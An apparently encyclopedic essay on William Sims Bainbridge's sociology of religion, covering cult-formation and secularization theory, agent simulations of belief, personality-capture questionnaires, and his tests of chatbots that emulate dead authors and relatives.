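The general theory explains why people want compensators, but not where new ones come from. Bainbridge and Stark proposed three models of this in *Cult Formation* (1979). Much of the material came from Bainbridge's fieldwork with the Process Church and Scientology. Dawson reprinted the paper in *Cults and New Religious Movements* as a basic text for students.

In the psychopathology model, a troubled person has a vision during a mental crisis and builds a set of compensators to meet their own needs. If many others have similar problems, as during a war or an economic collapse, some of them accept the vision too. Their respect may even help cure the founder. Bainbridge and Stark gave the example of Mary Baker Eddy, who founded Christian Science. They also saw weaknesses in the model, since most mental patients never start a cult, and a founder whom everybody ridicules may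 develop signs of paranoia as a result.

The entrepreneur model treats a cult as a business. Founders learn the trade in an earlier cult, then leave and sell a modified version of its product. H. Spencer Lewis built a Rosicrucian order in California around Egyptian symbols and mailed his followers green lessons covered in hieroglyphics. A rival, Rose Dawn, then sold red lessons with Mayan hieroglyphics. Bainbridge and Stark compared Scientology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose former employees had started more than 200 companies. Founders are not necessarily frauds, since satisfied customers can convince them that the product works.

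The subculture-evolution model needs no single founder. A group tries to get some reward, fails, and slowly replaces the reward with compensators, while a social implosion like the one in the Process Church cuts the group off from outsiders. Bainbridge had found another case among spaceflight enthusiasts in the Committee for the Future, founded in 1970, which planned to put a demonstration colony on the Moon with a surplus Saturn V rocket. When the plan proved unaffordable, the committee's conventions turned into encounter groups, and members took up parapsychology and rituals of psychic fusion.

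Bainbridge and Stark called the models compatible because one group can fit all of them at different times. This makes the models useful to a historian as a checklist but also hard to refute, since almost any founder will look ill, ambitious or surrounded by friends, and the paper gives no estimate of how often each process occurs.

Stark and Bainbridge also sorted cults by how much they offer, a distinction developed in their 1980 article. An audience cult provides entertainment or a mild thrill and has no real members. Their example was the public that followed Uri Geller, who toured America in 1973 bending spoons. A client cult sells a particular service, such as psychic healing, to returning customers. A cult movement has committed members and offers general compensators, which makes it a full religion. Client cults often grow into cult movements.

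### Does secularization limit itself?

In *The Future of Religion* (1985), Stark and Bainbridge used surveys, censuses, historical cases and fieldwork to argue that religion would survive the advance of science and education. Many sociologists in the 1970s had expected it to fade. Stark and Bainbridge agreed that particular churches decline. Churches retreat to vaguer claims as science disproves their more specific ones, and they accommodate the surrounding society as their members prosper. But people still die and still want compensators. Secularization therefore leads some of the discontented to form sects that revive the old faith, and leaves people who have lost touch with the tradition open to a new one.

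Stark and Bainbridge expected cults to be most common where churches were weakest, and they tested this by comparing American states. They measured church strength with membership counts from 1971 and 1980. doc.surf's *Unchurched Belt* reports that California, Oregon and Washington had the lowest membership in the country in 1971, and that the pattern had barely changed by 1980. To measure cult activity, they used J. Gordon Melton's encyclopedia of American religions to locate the headquarters of 501 groups. California had 167 of them, or about 7.9 per million residents, compared with 2.3 per million nationally. They found a similar pattern in the federal religious census of 1926, when Theosophy and Christian Science also did best where church membership was low.

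The comparison supports a link between weak churches and new religions, though a looser one than the theory needs. Counting headquarters doesn't measure membership, since a headquarters may serve ten people or ten thousand. New Mexico had more cults per person than California, yet Christianity Today, reporting on a later count in 1992, listed it among the few Western states where church members were numerous. Migration may also explain part of the pattern. People who have just moved west have left behind both their congregation and the relatives who would object to their joining a cult, so moving could lower church membership and raise cult membership without either causing the other.

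Wallis and Bruce objected more simply that the new movements are far too small to replace what the churches have lost. They also defined secularization differently, as the diminishing social significance of religion (Into the Clarities, *Roy Wallis & Steve Bruce, “Secularization”*, 2015). By that definition, a few thousand meditators in Los Angeles don't reverse secularization, because they do nothing to restore a church's influence over schools, laws or marriages.

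Stark and Bainbridge argued that most cults fail, but that one success can be enough, as it was with Christianity. In 1984, Stark offered the Mormon church as a modern candidate. It had under 5 million members in 1980, and he projected that it would have about 64 million by 2080 if it grew by 30 percent a decade, and more than 260 million if it grew by 50 percent. By the church's own count, it had nearly 17 million members in 2020, between the two projected paths, but its growth over the previous decade had slowed to about 18 percent.

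Other evidence since 1985 mostly supports Wallis and Bruce. Paul Heelas and Linda Woodhead surveyed the English town of Kendal for *The Spiritual Revolution* (2005) and found that 7.9 percent of people were in church on a typical Sunday, while only 1.6 percent took part in alternative spiritual activities in a typical week, even counting yoga. In the United States, more than nine in ten adults named a religious preference until about 1990, but fewer than eight in ten did by 2020. New religions appear where old ones weaken, but they have replaced only a small part of the loss.

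Stark and Bainbridge responded to these trends in opposite ways. In *Secularization, R.I.P.*, Stark wanted to abandon the idea of secularization altogether, and mocked failed predictions such as Thomas Jefferson's that every young man in the country would die a Unitarian. However, a forecast that gets the date wrong may still be right about the direction of change.

Bainbridge came to take the decline of religion more seriously. In *Across the Secular Abyss* (2007) he treated a society without faith as a real and dangerous prospect, and counted falling birth rates among the risks. A decade later he wrote *Dynamic Secularization*, which the World Religions and Spirituality Project lists with the subtitle *Information Technology and the Tension Between Religion and Science*. By 2024 he was writing that secularization threatens the stability of traditional religions, and that some of their functions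 may pass to subcultures such as *Star Wars* fandom.

Bainbridge still holds, as he did in 1985, that people will always want compensators, but he no longer assumes that new religions will supply them. Under the definition in *A Theory of Religion*, a fandom that does not require belief in the supernatural isn't a religion. If it replaces the churches in supplying compensators, religion has declined, much as Bruce predicted.

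### *God from the Machine*

Stark and Bainbridge admitted in 1987 that their theory needed several revisions before anyone could express it in exact mathematical form. Bainbridge attempted part of this work with computer simulations. In *God from the Machine* (2006), he invented a town called Cyburg with 44,100 simulated inhabitants, or agents, each a small set of numbers in a computer's memory with rules for changing them. The chapters cover segregation, recruitment, fellowship, trust, cooperation, faith and culture. In most chapters, Bainbridge gave the agents religious beliefs and watched how these spread or affected relationships. In the chapter on faith, he gave them none, to see whether belief would appear.

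박 (2019), in *종교적 인공지능 시뮬레이션*, a Korean study by a theologian whose name is romanized as Park, describes the experiment in detail. Cyburg is now a colony on Mars, half men and half women, whose settlers have never heard of religion. They belong to four groups of 11,025, each of which makes one thing that everybody needs:

| Group | Uses each round | Makes each round |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant owners | nothing | 500 units of energy |
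| Ice miners | 250 energy | 500 units of water |
| Farmers | 250 water | 500 units of food |
| Oxygen producers | 125 energy, 125 water | 500 units of air |

The settlers also want love and life. Each starts with 1,000 units of life and loses one per round. No one can make more or trade any away, but the settlers don't know this at first.

The agents learn by trial and error. For each of the six things it wants, an agent stores numbers that represent how strongly it expects to get that thing from each kind of partner. These numbers start out random and change as trades succeed or fail. The agent usually approaches the kind of partner that looks most promising. It also has to guess how many groups the colony contains. It has room in memory for four, but it may sort everyone it meets into only two or three.

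Bainbridge ran the model for 1,000 rounds, a full lifetime. The settlers learned where to get water and air. Their expectations of getting life from any real group fell close to zero, because no real group could provide it. Most of their remaining expectation was attached to the empty categories, which accounted for 74.8 percent of one ice miner's total expectation of finding life and 88.45 percent of one power plant owner's. Bainbridge interpreted this as faith in supernatural beings, since the agents were looking for life from partners who did not exist. When the power plant owner sorted the colony correctly into four groups, no category was left over, and its hope of more life disappeared.

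These percentages describe two sample agents, so they don't show how strong "faith" was across Cyburg. Still, the result does more than restate the axioms. It suggests that an unmet wish produces a god only if the believer also has a vacant place in their picture of the world, a condition that is easy to miss in the verbal theory.

A simulation like this can show that a theory is logically coherent. Bainbridge had to turn every vague phrase into an instruction, so a hidden contradiction or missing step had a good chance of showing up when the program ran. The first six axioms, with some added assumptions about memory and categories, lead agents to look for a supplier of life who doesn't exist. But Bainbridge chose those assumptions, and he made life desirable and impossible to trade and let the agents consider partners who did not exist. 박 similarly writes that in this kind of learning the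 designer must fix the rewards and the environment in advance, and that the agents' belief has none of the symbols, feelings or bodily practice of human religion.

A successful simulation also doesn't rule out other explanations. Cognitive scientists such as Stewart Guthrie and Pascal Boyer trace belief in gods to people's tendency to see intentions behind noises, storms and misfortunes. A programmer could build that tendency into simulated agents and get believers too. To choose between the two accounts, researchers need evidence about actual people, such as whether those who most fear death are also the most inclined to believe.

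## Questionnaires, personality capture and recent work with chatbots

Bainbridge turned to questionnaires for evidence about actual people. An ordinary survey asks a thousand or more people a limited set of questions, and the researcher cares about the totals. In the late 1990s he began planning the reverse, in which one person would answer thousands of questions so that the answers described that person in particular. This was his approach to personality capture. A computer might later use the record to imitate the person, which is called emulation.

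By 1983, the computer scientist Janet Kolodner had built an early program of this kind, which simulated the memories of two US secretaries of state. She later worked at the NSF alongside Bainbridge. Bainbridge dated his own term there to 1992–2023 in "Consciousness and Culture", which Terasem Movement Transreligion published in 2023.

### Finding enough questions

Bainbridge needed far more items than any existing questionnaire contained. In 1997 he started The Question Factory, a website that used open-ended questions to gather material for fixed ones. In 1998 he added a question to Survey2000, the National Geographic Society's online survey, asking people to predict how the world would change over the next century. Nearly 20,000 people wrote an answer. He merged similar ideas and reduced the answers to 2,000 one-sentence predictions.

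Each prediction became an item that respondents rated twice, for how likely it is and for how good it would be. The second rating is more revealing about the person, because two people may be equally sure that something will happen while one hopes for it and the other dreads it. Together, the ratings also identify changes that someone wants but doesn't expect. In a 2024 article published by Terasem Movement Transreligion, Matthew Stevenson and Bainbridge wondered whether a list of such changes is "merely the respondent's Utopia" or a set of goals worth working toward.

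Bainbridge studied himself more thoroughly than he studied anyone else, and archived his answers to more than 100,000 questionnaire items. At ten seconds each, answering them would take about 280 hours. Few other people would do this, and the versions he later offered to the public are much shorter.

In a survey, a correlation usually shows whether people who score high on one question also score high on another. One of Bainbridge's early programs instead calculated correlations within a single person's answers. The user rated each quality in 800 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "honest" and "dishonest", for how good it was and how much of it they had. If the two sets of ratings rose and fell together, the program reported high self-esteem. In the sample report he printed, the correlation for a group of "judicial" qualities was 0.78, out of a maximum of 1, which the program labeled "extremely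 high self-esteem". The correlation alone doesn't justify that label, because a vain person, a truly upright one and one who merely wants to look good could all produce the same number.

### A hundred traits, rated twice

Psychologists often describe personality with the "Big Five": extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, and a fifth trait that some call openness and others intellect or imagination. Bainbridge wrote a program around a 100-item Big Five questionnaire by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. Michael Clancy turned it into an Android app, with support from Martine Rothblatt, the leader of the Terasem movement. Users rated each item twice on a scale from 1 to 8, first for how good it is for a person to have the trait and then for how well it described them. Bainbridge published results from 3,267 Americans in 2012 and from 5,081 in "Consciousness and Culture".

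| Item | How good (mean) | How well it fits me (mean) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love order and regularity | 5.7 | 5.6 | 0.54 |
| Have a rich vocabulary | 5.6 | 5.4 | 0.64 |
| Find it difficult to get down to work | 4.3 | 4.2 | 0.13 |
| Worry about things | 4.9 | 5.8 | 0.19 |

The middle of the scale is 4.5, so on the first item the average user mildly approved of loving order and claimed to love it to about the same degree. The correlation of 0.54 means that people who said they loved order also tended to think it a good trait, but only about 29 percent of the variation in one rating goes with variation in the other (0.54 squared is 0.29). In the last row, users reported worrying a good deal more than they thought desirable, which the ordinary test, with its single rating, would have missed.

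Bainbridge then calculated all 4,950 correlations between pairs of items and ran a factor analysis, a procedure that looks for groups of items, called dimensions, whose ratings rise and fall together. The analyst has to choose the number of dimensions or give the computer a rule for choosing it. When Bainbridge asked for five, he got essentially the Big Five. When he kept every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning it accounts for more of the variation than a single item does, he got 15. He concluded that the Big Five are useful for talking to the public but are "only a starting point" for describing an individual in detail.

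The number 15 depends heavily on that rule. William Zwick and Wayne Velicer, in *Comparison of Five Rules for Determining the Number of Components to Retain* (1986), tested it on data whose true structure they knew and found that it regularly kept too many dimensions, so Bainbridge's result doesn't show that personality has 15 dimensions. This may not matter much for his purpose, because someone trying to record one person, unlike a psychologist who wants a few stable traits for comparing thousands of people, loses little by keeping details that overlap.

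Bainbridge suspected that the app had reached an online transhumanist culture more than a cross-section of each state. He also noticed that personality varied little by region while musical taste varied a lot. The largest gap between the East South Central and Mountain states on the ten trait items he compared was 4.4 points out of 100. In the 1993 General Social Survey, 44.4 percent of people in the East South Central states liked gospel music very much, compared with 24.4 percent in the Mountain states. He took this as a reason to record tastes as well as traits. That is sensible, but the comparison exaggerates the difference, because an average rating usually varies less than the share of people who give the strongest answer.

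Bainbridge knew that self-descriptions are not enough to capture a personality, and he proposed adding records of behavior from virtual worlds. He had run one character in *The Lord of the Rings Online* for 1,118 hours, and the game had logged 2,710 quests she completed. It is hard to say whose personality such a log captures, because he designed his characters to express different people's outlooks, including that of a sociologist he considered the opposite of J. R. R. Tolkien.

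### The move to LifeNaut

Terasem runs a free website, LifeNaut, where people build a "mindfile", a store of writing, pictures, video and test answers that documents one person. Bainbridge's questionnaires had been on a sister site, CyBeRev. In 2024 Terasem merged the two sites, and in September of that year it put revised versions of his questionnaires on LifeNaut. There are four modules of 500 statements each:

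| Module | First rating | Second rating | Main source of the statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2100 | How likely it is | How good or bad the effect would be | Survey2000 |
| Beliefs | How true it is | How important it is to the user | Sociology publications and a 2001 follow-up survey |
| Experiences | How good or bad it would be | How recently it happened to the user | 1,025 people's accounts of recent events |
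| Self | How good the quality is | How much of it the user has | Pairs of opposite adjectives |

The Experiences module drew on responses from 1,025 members of The Family, a religious commune Bainbridge had surveyed for *The Endtime Family*. He had asked them to describe things they had recently done and things that had made them happy or unhappy. Stevenson and Bainbridge valued these respondents for the "dynamic natures of their lives", and added items from other sources for balance. LifeNaut users therefore measure their own lives partly against the experiences of The Family's members.

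The old site showed each statement with an eight-by-eight grid, so that one click gave both ratings. The grid offered 64 answers, none of them neutral. Stevenson and Bainbridge found that the answers bunched in the four corners, which suggested that many tired users were simply choosing "yes" or "no" on each question. The older CyBeRev records are therefore probably much less precise than a 64-answer grid implies. On LifeNaut, Stevenson and Bainbridge replaced the grid with two separate scales from −4 to +4, each with a zero. They expected this to give quicker and more accurate answers but had no results when they wrote.

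Questionnaires are only part of a mindfile. In the December 2025 issue of Terasem Movement Transreligion's journal, Terasem's vice president, Ruben Novoa, recommended that people spend twenty minutes a day on their mindfiles for five years, or about 600 hours. He also acknowledged that the "mindware" needed to turn a mindfile into a conscious being does not exist.

### Interviewing a dead editor

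Chatbots were a more modest use for such records. In "Artificial Intelligence for the Humanities: Chatbots of Authors", also from 2024, Bainbridge used ChatGPT-4 to interview John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* from 1937 until his death in 1971. LifeNaut supplied the software, which converted each text that Bainbridge uploaded into a list of statements or questions and answers, and then drew on that list in conversation.

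Some of the results impressed Bainbridge. The program correctly inferred from the last pages of a 1940 story that a robot had tried to revive a dead ambassador using recordings of his voice. It also gave a reasonable account of Campbell's plans for the magazine after Bainbridge uploaded ten of Campbell's early editorials.

Other tests went less well. Bainbridge asked the simulated Campbell what kinds of fiction there were besides science fiction, fantasy and historical novels, and the program listed mystery, romance, thrillers and horror. He searched the editorials he had uploaded and found none of those words. The program had drawn on its general knowledge, but its answer did not indicate this. He then asked it to define science fiction four times, each time with a different set of texts. The four definitions overlapped but differed in emphasis, and they relied on the word "genre", which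 Campbell had never used in twenty editorials. A summary of Campbell's 1949 editorial on prophecy kept his general points but omitted his main example, nuclear power for spacecraft.

At the end, Bainbridge uploaded the text of his own article, instructed the program to be Campbell, and asked about the meaning of his life. The reply was one sentence about expanding the boundaries of science fiction and "inspiring countless minds". An admirer could have written that about almost any editor. Alec Nevala-Lee's group biography *Astounding* (2018) portrays a much stranger man, who helped L. Ron Hubbard launch Dianetics, the forerunner of Scientology, and later used his editorials to defend racial segregation. The twenty editorials Bainbridge chose all date from 1937 to 1942, before any of this. A harder test would have been to ask about a subject on which Campbell disagreed with nearly everyone.

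Bainbridge concluded that chatbots can help users who have practical experience with them do historical and biographical research, but that they make many kinds of errors and nobody can fully rely on them. He thought someone like Campbell, who left a great deal of writing, could be revived "at least with moderate accuracy".

### Chatbots of relatives

A year later, in "Revival of Social Intelligence" (December 2025), Bainbridge tried the same method on his own ancestors, who had published a great deal. He argued that simulations of the dead had concentrated on individuals, although people are social and much of what they know is about one another. He wanted systems in which several simulated people could talk together.

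His experiments mostly show how far off that is. He uploaded his great-grandmother's account of a world tour, told the program to speak as her, and asked how a borrowed lamp had been broken in Beirut. It answered that she couldn't recall. According to her account, a ball came through the window, but this detail was missing from the program's list of questions and answers. When he asked a simulation of his great-grandfather, based on a long poem about weddings, how his marriage would turn out, the program predicted that it would grow stronger, but the couple spent the last two decades of the husband's life apart. A chatbot of Tolkien on another website claimed to have read a 1960 essay by a former student about a "four-letter word" in *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but it named an obscenity instead of the correct word, "know".

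The most revealing case is his grandfather, a surgeon who believed that slow digestion could cause mental illness and that surgery could cure it. Bainbridge uploaded an article by his grandfather arguing this and asked the program what causes psychosis. The answer included thyroid trouble and infections but omitted the digestive theory. Bainbridge guessed that current medical opinion had influenced the answer. If so, the program portrayed his grandfather inaccurately by correcting his views, though the same correction would be useful in medical advice.

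These failures are not equally serious. The lamp error was a retrieval problem, and current models can take in a whole book at once instead of relying on a list of extracts. It is harder to stop a model from replacing a person's odd opinions with ordinary ones, because it has learned mostly from ordinary ones.

### His stated views on artificial intelligence

Bainbridge's direct statements about AI policy are few and general. In the chatbot article he wrote that, for ethical reasons, chatbots should never be more than "tools under the control and for the benefit of human beings". He thought the press was right to raise questions about privacy and intellectual property, especially where authors had not agreed to the use of their work. With Stevenson, he wrote that chatbots "are becoming a reasonable means for emulating the person documented in a mindfile", but that users should experiment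 with them "rather than blindly trust them". In 2025 he mentioned privacy violations and "automatic indoctrination" among the ethical issues scholars had identified. He did not discuss in either article whether AI might escape human control or how governments should regulate it.

Giulio Prisco, the journal's co-editor, goes further. According to a summary in Terasem Movement Transreligion's 2026 issue, he argued at a Terasem meeting in December 2025 that future AI systems, though not today's chatbots, will deserve recognition as persons. This points to a difficulty in Bainbridge's position. If an emulation were a person who had survived death, it would be wrong to treat it as a tool, so his rule fits only emulations that are less than that.

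Much of his latest writing is about space. The journal's archive lists two of his articles in the first issue of 2025, one on the cosmic ideas of Marvin Minsky and two Russian thinkers and the other on exploring the universe. In a 2026 article, he used Wikipedia page views to follow public interest in Artemis II, the flight that took four astronauts around the Moon that April. Views of the mission's page rose from 427,011 in March to 4,637,060 in April. He compared a page view to a questionnaire answer, though a view shows what someone looked up but not what they thought of it. "Transformation of Astronaut Intelligence", his other article in that issue, returns to personality and includes a section on creating new questionnaires.

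### How well can a model imitate one person?

Nobody can ask Campbell whether the answers in Bainbridge's chatbot tests were right, but researchers who simulate living people can check their results. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives. They then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer the General Social Survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's own about 69 percent of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 percent of the time, so the model reproduced their answers about 85 percent as well as they did themselves.

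That is a strong result, but much of it doesn't depend on detailed knowledge of the individual. A model given only a participant's age, sex, race and politics scored about 71 percent on the same measure, and the two-hour interview added about 14 percentage points.

A later test used a method closer to Bainbridge's, with less encouraging results. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built digital "twins" from people's answers to more than 500 questions, about the length of one LifeNaut module. They compared the twins with the real people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2, and the twins varied less than the people did. Detailed records helped somewhat in predicting how people would differ from one another but hardly at all in predicting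 a given person's exact answer. Newer models may well do better, but on this evidence a long questionnaire captures less of a person than its length suggests, and an interview in the person's own words may work better.

### Is a record a kind of survival?

Even a perfect imitation of a person might be somebody else. Francis Erdman wrote in the December 2025 issue that if a person's mental pattern stopped and an exact replica started later, outsiders could not tell the difference, but from the inside the replica would be a different subject. If a company ran two chatbots from a living person's mindfile, that person would feel nothing that happened to either.

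Some philosophers think this worry is misplaced. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is the continuation of a person's memories, intentions and character, whether or not the result is strictly the same person. Parfit's view would help Bainbridge if a mindfile carried over enough of these, but the four LifeNaut modules yield 4,000 ratings of statements written mostly by other people, which capture very little of a person's mental life.

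Bainbridge has answered the objection by allowing for more than one kind of immortality. In *Personality Capture and Emulation* (2014) he treated preservation as gradually improvable. The strongest kind would continue a person's consciousness. In 2023 he wrote that "we do not need to die" if civilization can learn to preserve people's memories and translate them into AI, but a year later he wrote that the technology for full immortality may never exist. The weaker kind needs no new technology. He observed that written memories can "at least partially bring a person back to life" in the mind of someone who reads them.

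The weaker claim is hard to dispute, but it is equally true of a diary or a box of letters. A chatbot is easier to question than a diary, but some of its answers may be made up, and a reader who never knew the person has no way to notice.

In Bainbridge's theory with Stark, the stronger claim is a compensator, because it offers endless life on terms that nobody can check today. It doesn't appeal to the supernatural, so by their definition it isn't religious, even when an organization that calls itself a "transreligion" makes it. Unlike heaven, it can be partly tested. In 2012 Rothblatt announced a decades-long experiment in which psychologists would compare a living person with software built from that person's records. Passing would show that the imitation was good, which people who raise the objection already accept.
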